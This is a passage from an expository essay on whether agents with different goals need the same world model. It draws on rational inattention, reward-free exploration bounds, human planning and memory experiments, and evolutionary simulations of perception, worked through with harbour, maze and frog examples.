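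An agent that doesn't know a fact has to guess, and is right half the time. Knowing about storms raises either agent's expected payoff from 3 to 6, so the storm fact is worth 3 to each. The tide fact is worth 1.5 to the company only, and the bird fact is worth 1.5 to the bird-watcher only. Suppose that gathering, storing and using a fact lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount for every fact. A third agent will get one of the two goals, with equal probability, but has to choose its facts before it finds out which goal it has.

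| Price per fact | Shipping company | Bird-watcher | Agent that may get either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1.5 to 3 | Storm | Storm | Storm |
| 0.75 to 1.5 | Storm, tide | Storm, birds | Storm |
| Below 0.75 | Storm, tide | Storm, birds | All three |

Agents can become less alike as knowledge becomes easier to acquire. Here, the company and the bird-watcher have the same model when facts are hard to learn, but different models when facts are easy to learn, because the company has no reason to learn about the birds even if doing so takes no effort.

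Two agents can share a model that isn't sufficient for other goals, as with the customs officer and the smuggler. At a price of 2, the shared model would be worthless to someone who didn't mind storms and cared only about finding birds. At a price of 1, the company's model isn't sufficient even for the bird-watcher, who would earn 7.5 with it and 9 with her own, before paying for the facts.

The agent that may get either goal will pay only 0.75 for the tide fact, because it has an even chance of not needing it. So it knows less than either specialist at prices between 0.75 and 1.5. The theorems suggesting that agents with many goals need more knowledge assume that the agent has to do well at all its goals, but an agent that pays for its knowledge may prefer to do a little worse.

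### Paying for part of a fact

Economists have a general rule for choices like these, which they call *rational inattention*. In its original form, from Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, an agent's actions can depend on its observations only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information. A common later version replaces the limit with a price. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, explain, the agent then chooses what to learn and how to act so as to maximise

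expected utility − λ × information

Here λ is the penalty for each unit of information. The amount of information is the average reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the world. Learning the result of a fair coin toss counts as about 0.69 units.

The limit and the price are closely related. If the company has room for only one fact, it will keep the storm fact, and room for a second would be worth 1.5 to it. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets the price this way, as the value of a manager's attention if she used it for something else.

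Under this rule an agent can buy part of a fact, such as a forecast that is right 80% of the time. When both answers are equally likely, the best accuracy to buy is

1 / (1 + e^(−stake/λ))

where the stake is what the agent earns by acting rightly, and e is about 2.718. The harbour then looks like this:

| λ | Accuracy about storms | Company's accuracy about tides, or bird-watcher's about birds | Share of each agent's information that is about storms |
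|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 51% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% | 70% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% | 79% |

The company's accuracy about birds is always 50%, since it has nothing at stake. The two agents' models now differ at every price, because each agent always buys at least a little information about the thing only it cares about. In the earlier version, their models were the same at some prices only because the agents couldn't buy part of a fact. But the models still have more in common when information is expensive, with the shared part rising from about half of what each agent knows towards four fifths.

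This depends on storms being hard to predict as well as important. If a storm comes on only one day in a hundred, an agent that always assumes calm weather is right 99% of the time. That is better than the 95% accuracy it would aim for at λ = 2, so neither agent watches for storms. The company knows something about tides and the bird-watcher knows something about birds, but they have no knowledge in common, even though storms still matter most to both. If λ falls below about 1.3, both start to watch for storms, so in this case making information easier to get makes them more alike. Maćkowiak and colleagues use the theory to explain why people prepare too little for rare events such as pandemics and financial crises.

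The rule assigns the same cost to every unit of information, however hard it is to get. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat Sims's example of an oil prospector who can find out whether there is oil only by drilling a test well. They also note that people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, though both answers contain the same amount of information. The rule therefore seems better suited to the cost of storing information than to the cost of gathering it. If the radio broadcasts the storm warning and the tide times together, but finding the birds means a two-hour walk, the bird-watcher may well know the tide times but not where the birds are.

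Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply a similar trade-off to whole world models. Their method looks for the simplest model that keeps the agent's losses below a chosen amount, or the best model that the agent's capacity allows. It judges a simplification by how much the values the agent plans with change, so it relies on value equivalence. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) explains that the agent then uses its capacity to model the parts of the world it needs for planning.

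One of Arumugam and Van Roy's examples is like a much larger harbour. The agent's world is made up of many small, separate worlds, and the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n at each step. They suggest that the agent can learn about the first few and ignore the rest, because each of the rest contributes so little. But together the rest may matter a great deal. With a million small worlds, the first thousand could give up to about 7.5 per step and the others up to about 6.9. One action affects all the small worlds at once, so an agent might not be able to collect much of that 6.9. If it could, two goals might depend on the same thousand most important things and still have nearly half of their possible reward depend on different ones.

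### Preparing for every possible goal

Researchers in learning theory measure the cost of gathering knowledge by how much experience an agent needs. The agent that Jin and colleagues studied explores first and receives its goal afterwards. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, build on that work and compare this with preparing for goals from a limited list. Their results use four quantities:

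- S is the number of states.
- A is the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an *episode*, which is one attempt from start to finish.
- ε is how far the agent's expected total reward may fall short of the best possible, when each step pays between 0 and 1.

| What the agent prepares for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One reward function | SAH³/ε² |
| A polynomial number of reward functions, fixed in advance | SAH³/ε² |
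| Every possible reward function | S²AH³/ε² |

A polynomial number grows no faster than some fixed power of S, A and H, such as S². The formulas leave out constants, logarithms and terms that matter little when ε is very small. With 1,000 states, preparing for every possible goal takes 1,000 times as much experience as preparing for one.

A traveller choosing between two ferries shows where the extra factor of S comes from. Each ferry goes to one of 1,000 islands at random, and each is slightly more likely to reach some islands than others. If the traveller knows what every island pays, she only has to compare the two ferries' average payments. The number of trips this takes doesn't depend on how many islands there are.

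If she has to be ready for any list of payments, she needs to know which islands each ferry is more likely to reach, because the payments could be on exactly the islands she is wrong about. Jin and colleagues prove that the number of trips she needs then grows in proportion to the number of islands. In a world with many such harbours, she has to learn about the ferries from each one, so the total grows with S². Ridel and Cohen let the ferries' odds change at every step, and prove that no method can do better than S²AH³/ε² in the worst case.

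Preparing for more goals takes surprisingly little extra experience. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the experience needed for N goals grows only in proportion to log N. Going from a thousand goals to a million doubles log N. The traveller can use the same trips to estimate the average payment under every list, and more lists only make it more likely that one of her estimates will be badly wrong by chance. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to mark each of 1,000 states as good or bad, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to the number of states, so preparing for all of them brings back the extra factor of S.

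These results support the overlap claim, at least for the experience that goals require. Zhang and colleagues' agent ignores rewards while it explores. Suppose it explores long enough that, for any single goal chosen without looking at its records, the records have a 99% chance of being good enough. Then for any population of goals, however we weight them, the records will on average be good enough for at least 99% of it. The exceptions are goals that happen to reward the things the records get wrong. So an agent may need no more experience to prepare for nearly all goals than to prepare for one difficult goal.

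The results count against the sufficiency claim if it is meant to cover every goal. An agent that stops exploring once it has enough experience for its own goal may have only a thousandth of what it would need for every goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent guided by one task may also neglect parts of the world that matter for others. An agent may need even less experience than the figure for one goal suggests, because that figure is a worst case. For example, an agent that starts next to the exit of a thousand-room house can find the way out in a few attempts and learn almost nothing about the house.

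The thousandfold gap also appears only when the agent has to be extremely accurate. Ridel and Cohen's guarantee for a limited list of goals has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε, which is larger than the first unless ε is below about 1/(SH). With 1,000 states and 10 steps, if the constants are equal, their method needs about 500 times as much experience to handle every goal as to handle one when ε is 0.0001, but only about 11 times as much when ε is 0.01. Zhang and colleagues' method lacks this term, but its main term is H² times as large, so the gap in the same world would be roughly tenfold at any accuracy, ignoring logarithms.

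The exact formulas depend on what researchers assume about rewards and time. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) assumes that the total reward is at most 1 and that the transition rule never changes. Preparing for every goal then takes about S²A/ε² episodes. This number hardly depends on the length of an episode, but it still grows with S².

All of these results are for worlds where learning about one state reveals nothing about any other. Most worlds have more structure. Someone who has learned how the tide behaves at one pier doesn't have to start again at the next. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, studied worlds that the agent can describe with d known features, such as wind, depth and current. The chance of each next state is a weighted sum of the features, and so is the reward.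 In the worst case, the experience needed is proportional to d² whether the agent prepares for every goal or just one, though the dependence on H may differ. With ten features, d² is 100 however many states the harbour has.

This result supports the sufficiency claim much better, but "every goal" now means every goal whose reward is a weighted sum of the same features. If the features are wind, depth and current, the theorem covers many goals a ship might have, but not goals that depend on where the dunlins are. The agent also has to know the features before it starts. Choosing them is a large part of modelling a world, and the theorem doesn't show that agents with different goals would choose the same ones.

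### What flexibility costs

The online essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes between being able to build a system for any goal and building one system that can switch goals while it is running. The second kind of system would keep its world model, planner and reward function separate, so an engineer would give it a new goal by replacing only the reward function.

The essay argues that engineers often don't build systems this way because planning from a model at every step takes too much computation. Instead, they train model-free agents, which need less computation to run but may do very badly if the reward changes. Engineers can reduce computation further by training the whole system on reward alone, so it learns only what helps earn that reward. According to the essay, the information it leaves out "cannot be recovered". Full flexibility would require learning and storing facts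 that might be useful for some possible goal, and giving up shortcuts that work only for the present one.

The essay is right that all three costs favour specialisation, but it overstates how much specialised systems lose. Letcher and colleagues' experiments showed that an agent's values can contain enough information to plan for new goals, though not facts that make no difference to those values. The essay also accepts that flexibility comes in degrees. It describes a curve from low-cost specialists to high-cost generalists, and says that the future depends on how steep the curve is. If a small increase in cost gave much more flexibility, a few general systems might handle most tasks. Otherwise there might be many small, specialised ones.

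A reader's comment beneath the essay suggests why the curve may be less steep than it seems. *Foundation models*, which are first trained to predict a very wide range of material, tend to be good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given that material, which in practice means goals that people might have. The commenter thinks this is most true before engineers add training that rewards particular outcomes, though some of the flexibility probably survives it. On this view, one model, learned once by prediction, can serve many tasks, so nobody has to build a complete model for each new goal.

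### Learning once and sharing

Experiments give this reply some support. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 rewards unrelated to any task, such as rewards for being surprised or for reaching unfamiliar states. Agents explored to earn these rewards and built world models from their experience, without using task rewards. The researchers then trained policies for particular tasks inside those models. On 25 simulated movement tasks, many of these agents did as well as ones that had trained for the task from the start.

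They did much worse in Craftax, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The best agent playing from images reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained for the task. To get far, a player has to find resources and combine them in the right order over many actions, and an agent that isn't trying to do this may rarely see what happens when it works. This is a problem for the reply because Craftax is closer to a rich world than a simulated pair of legs is.

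*Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a robot planner that can follow new instructions without a new model. The model predicts what the robot's camera would see after each possible series of actions, and the planner picks the series whose predicted result best matches a written instruction. In simulation, the planner solved 87% of 288 tasks with unfamiliar instructions and visual signals, while ten systems that go directly from images and instructions to actions averaged 22%. The model relies on a network already trained on video and language, so much of the knowledge it used came from training that others had done.

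Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) say in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that the internal states of current world models are generally tied to the task they were trained on. Their model predicts rewards from a separate set of symbols that describe the world. It can adapt to a new reward function without further experience if the function uses the same symbols. As with Wagenmaker and colleagues' features, somebody has to choose these symbols beforehand, and that choice limits which goals the model can adapt to.

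In the harbour example, sharing a model lowers the total price. At a price of 1 per fact, the company and the bird-watcher buy two facts each, for a total of 4. If they buy one model together, they can have all three facts for 3, because they pay for the storm fact only once. They then have the same model, and it is sufficient for both of them. But a shared model includes only the facts that serve at least one buyer's goals, so they still wouldn't pay to count the barnacles on the north wall.

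Sharing a model also saves mainly on gathering facts. Once someone has learned a fact, others can copy it easily, but each of them still has to store it and compute with it. Suppose 0.9 of the price of a fact is for gathering it and 0.1 is for storing and using it, which each agent pays separately. After the two have bought the shared model, the company can save 0.1 by deleting the bird fact, and the bird-watcher can save 0.1 by deleting the tide fact. A large computer on shore might keep all three facts because the saving is so small. A small drone that has to run for hours on one battery would have more reason to delete whatever its job doesn't need.

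## Selective attention in agents with limited resources

Suppose a bird-watcher at the harbour has bought a telescope instead of a marine radio, so she can't hear the ships' messages. She points the telescope at the mudflats and never at the cranes. By evening she has forgotten the names of the ships that crossed her view. When she decides where to stand the next morning, she doesn't think about the pier's closing times, although she knows them by heart.

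Her goal has affected what she can sense, what she seeks out while learning, what she stores, and what she uses for the task at hand. She still remembers the closing times while she ignores them, so selecting what to use doesn't directly change her standing world model, the one she carries from task to task. Selection in sensing, learning and storage does change it. Evidence that people attend selectively therefore counts against the sameness claim only if we know at which stage the selection happens.

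### Planning with part of the picture

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied selection in use. They suppose that a planner considers only some of the causes and effects in a scene. Someone moving furniture might think about how the coffee table will slide when she pulls it, but not about the couch behind her. Ho and colleagues call such a simplified picture a *construal*, and define its value as

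VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here π_c is the plan that would be best if the construal c were the whole truth, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, and C(c) is the number of causes and effects in c.

In their experiments, people moved a circle across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal. Each maze had a cross of walls in the middle and seven obstacles. In the model, a construal's value falls by 1 for each step and by 1 for each obstacle it includes. Suppose an obstacle blocks a short route on the left, but a fourteen-step route on the right is open. A planner who leaves out that obstacle goes left and gets stuck. With the discount rate Ho and colleagues used, never reaching the goal counts as −100 and fourteen steps as about −13, so a construal with the obstacle has a value of about −14. Adding a second obstacle that lies on neither route would lower this to about −15 without improving the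 plan. The best construal therefore includes an obstacle the planner will never go near, and may leave out one that she passes.

After each of twelve mazes, 161 people rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings rose by about 0.13 for every standard deviation increase in the model's probability that an obstacle belonged in the construal. The model also predicted the ratings when the obstacles disappeared at the first move, which forced people to plan beforehand. Ho and colleagues tested ten other explanations, including an obstacle's distance from the path and how often a search program would run into it. On every measure, their model was one of the two most important predictors.

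The theory leaves open how people find a good construal. Calculating a construal's exact value requires considering the full scene, which takes more effort than planning with everything included. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people build the construal as they go. In their model, a planner imagines a route one step at a time and checks the visible scene for obstacles. If she finds one in the way, she adds it to her construal and plans again. She gradually forgets obstacles that haven't mattered for a while.

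To distinguish between the two theories, Chen and colleagues asked people to predict which of five bins a falling ball would land in. The ball would hit some objects without this affecting which bin it landed in. It would hit others only about half the time, but these had a large effect on where it landed. Ho and colleagues' theory predicts that people will remember the objects that affect the answer, whereas the just-in-time model predicts that they will remember the ones the imagined ball hits most often. People's memories correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of Ho and colleagues' theory.

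If Chen and colleagues are right, even two people with the same goal may notice different things. In a maze with two promising routes, someone who first imagines going left will discover the obstacle on the left, which someone who first imagines going right may never consider.

### What people remember

Memory tests are better evidence of what people store than awareness ratings are. After each maze, Ho and colleagues showed 78 people two possible positions for an obstacle and asked which was right. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's probability nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer. The mazes included obstacles that mattered to the plan but were far from the best path, so people weren't just remembering what they had passed.

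One of the control experiments bears more directly on the sameness claim. New participants saw the same mazes for as long as the planners had, but had to press a key when a red dot appeared, and then answered the same memory questions. Another group followed a trail of crumbs along the planners' routes without having to plan. After Ho and colleagues accounted for both groups' answers, an obstacle's relevance to the plan still helped predict what the planners remembered. So people who looked at the same maze for the same time, but with different goals, gained different knowledge of it.

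These differences concerned where things were in one maze that nobody would need again. Everyone who planned a route still knew that obstacles block movement and that the arrow keys move the circle. The experiments therefore suggest that goals affect memory for particular facts, but they give no reason to think that goals affect knowledge of the general rules.

People also attend to facts that their goal doesn't require. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of the maze experiments and ran a new one with 35 people. When people were aware of an obstacle, they tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, whether or not those mattered. The researchers modelled this as a spotlight that averages an obstacle's relevance with that of its neighbours within three squares. For example, an obstacle with a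 relevance of 0.1 whose neighbours average 0.8 gets a new score of 0.45. This model predicted people's reports better than the original theory in all three sets of data.

People also came closer to the ideal construal when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. But some people tended to focus on one side of a maze even when both sides mattered. In the new experiment, the obstacles disappeared after six seconds, so people could no longer take an obstacle they had overlooked into account when planning.

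Paying attention to a place can also mean picking up irrelevant facts about it, which could make different agents' knowledge more alike or less alike. If a bird-watcher studies a mudflat next to a shipping company's channel, she may learn about ships by accident. If the mudflat is at the other end of the harbour, the irrelevant facts she picks up will be about a different place from the one the company watches.

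While the maze was on the screen, people in these experiments could look at it again, so they didn't need to store all of it to form their simple picture. In Chen and colleagues' model, the visible scene serves as a kind of external memory. They suggest that planning works differently in a familiar town, where people may start from landmarks they remember from earlier journeys. People could then have a fuller picture of the town in memory, but what it contained would depend on where those journeys had gone.

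### Different goals, different data

Two agents can follow the same learning rule and still reach different conclusions because their goals lead them to different evidence. Suppose a causeway across a bay is passable nine days in ten. A baker tries it on her way to market, finds it flooded, and takes the longer road from then on. A mussel gatherer works on the causeway and tries to cross it every day. Both estimate the chance that it is passable as

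(successful crossings + 1) / (attempts + 2)

After 100 days, with 90 successful crossings, the gatherer's estimate is 91/102, or about 0.89. The baker's is still 1/3. If her first attempt had succeeded, her estimate would have been 2/3, and she might have kept using the causeway and learned how reliable it was. Her goal lets her correct an estimate that is too high, but not one that is too low.

This kind of error is hard to fix with a better learning rule. Chu and colleagues describe a level of ability at which a system revises its world model when its predictions fail. The baker could have that ability and still be wrong about the causeway, because she never goes there to see her prediction fail. She could explore without regard to her goal, as in reward-free exploration, or ask the gatherer, but either would take time she might prefer to spend baking.

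In one version of the maze task, Ho and colleagues observed which obstacles people chose to look at. People saw only the start, the goal and the central walls, and had to move the mouse over an obstacle to reveal it. On two sets of mazes, with 167 and 179 people, an increase of one standard deviation in an obstacle's relevance roughly doubled the odds that someone would reveal it. The just-in-time model predicted these choices better than the original theory, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 against 0.65 and 0.74. That makes sense, because people can't judge how useful an obstacle will be before they find it, but they can check whether something blocks the route they are imagining.

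Anyone who never revealed an obstacle had no information about it to store or ignore. Similarly, two people who started in the same hidden maze with different goals would know different parts of it, even if they had perfect memories.

### Senses shaped by goals

Evolution can restrict an animal's information even earlier, by shaping its senses. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, argue that natural selection doesn't favour accurate perception. They compare two strategies for an animal with fixed senses. With the "truth" strategy, the animal identifies the most probable state of the world behind each signal and chooses the signal whose state has the highest payoff. With the "fitness-only" strategy, it chooses the signal with the highest average payoff across all the states that could lie behind it, weighted by their probabilities.

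Suppose a fox can dig in a dark burrow or a pale one. A dark burrow has a 40% chance of containing a rabbit, worth 10 to the fox, a 30% chance of containing a toad, worth nothing, and a 30% chance of being empty. A pale burrow always contains a vole, worth 6. A fox with the truth strategy digs in the dark burrow, because its most likely occupant is a rabbit, and gets 4 on average, while one with the fitness-only strategy digs in the pale burrow and gets 6. Prakash and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that it supports the *interface theory of perception*, which holds that our senses evolved to guide useful behaviour and to hide what the world is really like.

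This conclusion is stronger than the comparison justifies. Both foxes have the same senses, but the successful one considers more of what a dark burrow might contain. The theorem is a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that the fox would do better with less accurate senses. The theorem is a bigger problem for the sufficiency claim, because evolution could leave the fox with only the averages, 4 for dark burrows and 6 for pale ones. If the fox then needed toads, it couldn't use those averages to decide where to dig.

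Earlier simulations tested the interface theory more directly by letting the senses evolve. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that those simulations gave each animal only one task. They describe a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty pools. A sense that registers very fresh and very salty pools as the same would be enough for laying eggs. But if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, a hungry frog needs to tell those pools apart.

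Berke and colleagues simulated animals that saw each of a resource's eleven possible amounts as either red or green. Perception counted as accurate if one colour covered all the smaller amounts and the other covered all the larger ones, which is true of only about 1% of the possible colour schemes. In each run, a population of 1,000 animals chose among resources, reproduced according to their payoffs and mutated over 1,500 generations. Accurate perception became the most common type in 8% of runs with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000.

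The variety of the tasks mattered as well as their number. In a second set of simulations with two tasks, accurate perception won in about 10% of runs when the tasks were nearly identical, 91% when their payoffs overlapped by half, and 100% when they overlapped very little.

These results depend on the animal's senses staying the same when its goal changes. If the frog could see one way when laying eggs and another when feeding, neither way would have to be accurate. Many psychologists think that goals can change what people see only by directing attention, but Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial. An animal with more separate senses than tasks could also devote a sense to each task. Berke and colleagues allow that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle.

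Accurate senses could also lack detail. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of the animals divided the eleven amounts as evenly as possible, into groups of five and six. They could tell a small amount from a large one, but not a 1 from a 4. Still, separate populations settled on almost the same division, which is evidence that a broad range of goals can lead to similar senses.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general version of the result. If an animal must use the same senses for every task, the best senses preserve exactly the distinctions its tasks require, as long as they have enough capacity. Senses with too little capacity should merge the states where doing so causes the least harm. For equally common states, the harm from merging two of them is proportional to the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over the tasks.

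To apply this to the frog, suppose fresh, brackish and salty pools are equally common. Only brackish pools are good for eggs, with a payoff of 1, and only fresh pools are good for feeding, also with a payoff of 1. Every other payoff is zero. If nine tasks in ten are laying eggs, the average squared differences are:

| Pools the frog can't tell apart | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| Fresh and salty | 0.1 |
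| Brackish and salty | 0.9 |
| Fresh and brackish | 1 |

With only two signals, this frog should use the same signal for fresh and salty pools. A frog that feeds nine times in ten should instead use the same signal for brackish and salty pools. With three signals, both frogs should distinguish all three kinds of pool. So animals with limited capacity and the same goals can need different senses if they pursue those goals in different proportions.

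A single goal can also require more accurate perception than the interface theory suggests if the animal has to find better conditions. Dalla Riva discusses an argument by the psychologist Barton Anderson that an animal can't work out which way to go from a signal that only means "bad". A frog in an estuary might need to move upstream if the water is too salty and downstream if it is too fresh. If the frog sensed both conditions only as "bad", it could accept or reject a pool but wouldn't know which direction to take to find a better one.

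### Selection from a shared model

Someone who believes that almost every goal requires the same knowledge can say that agents with different goals have the same world model but attend to different parts of it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) show how this could work. Their simulated drivers all rely on a general policy that can handle every kind of object on the road, but a filter hides some objects before the policy chooses an action. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice drives over two icy patches and risks sliding into parked cars. An observer might conclude that this driver had never learned about ice, but the general policy would have avoided the ice if the filter had not hidden it.

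The defence therefore explains many cases in which people act as if they knew different things. It also fits the finding in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026) that people put less effort into planning when the world is less predictable, and choose as if chance played no part. Someone can know that a ferry is often late and still plan as if it will be on time.

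But sharing a model wouldn't guarantee that agents could use it for a new goal. In two studies with 377 and 294 adults, *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* found that people avoid complicated representations and also avoid switching between simplified ones. They may keep using an old simplification after it is no longer the best one. An agent could therefore have all the knowledge a new goal requires and still plan badly.

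The defence can't explain differences in information that agents never acquired. The baker can't recall the causeway's record by paying more attention, and a frog can't recover a distinction that its senses don't make. The memory results are harder to interpret, because the planners and the people watching for a red dot may both have stored the whole maze and differed only in what they could retrieve. This seems unlikely, because the questions offered two positions to choose between, which makes retrieval easier. But the experiments don't rule it out.

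What an agent uses can also affect what it remembers. In Chen and colleagues' model, objects enter memory because the planner's simulation encounters them, and fade when the simulation no longer needs them. If long-term memory works in a similar way, people who begin with the same knowledge but use different parts of it will gradually develop different models of the world.

A better test would have two groups study the same maze with different goals, then hide the obstacles and swap the goals without warning. If both groups had stored the same model of the maze, then after some time to adjust, each should plan its new route about as well as people who had that goal from the start. If they did much worse even with plenty of time and practice at switching, they probably hadn't stored what the new goal required.
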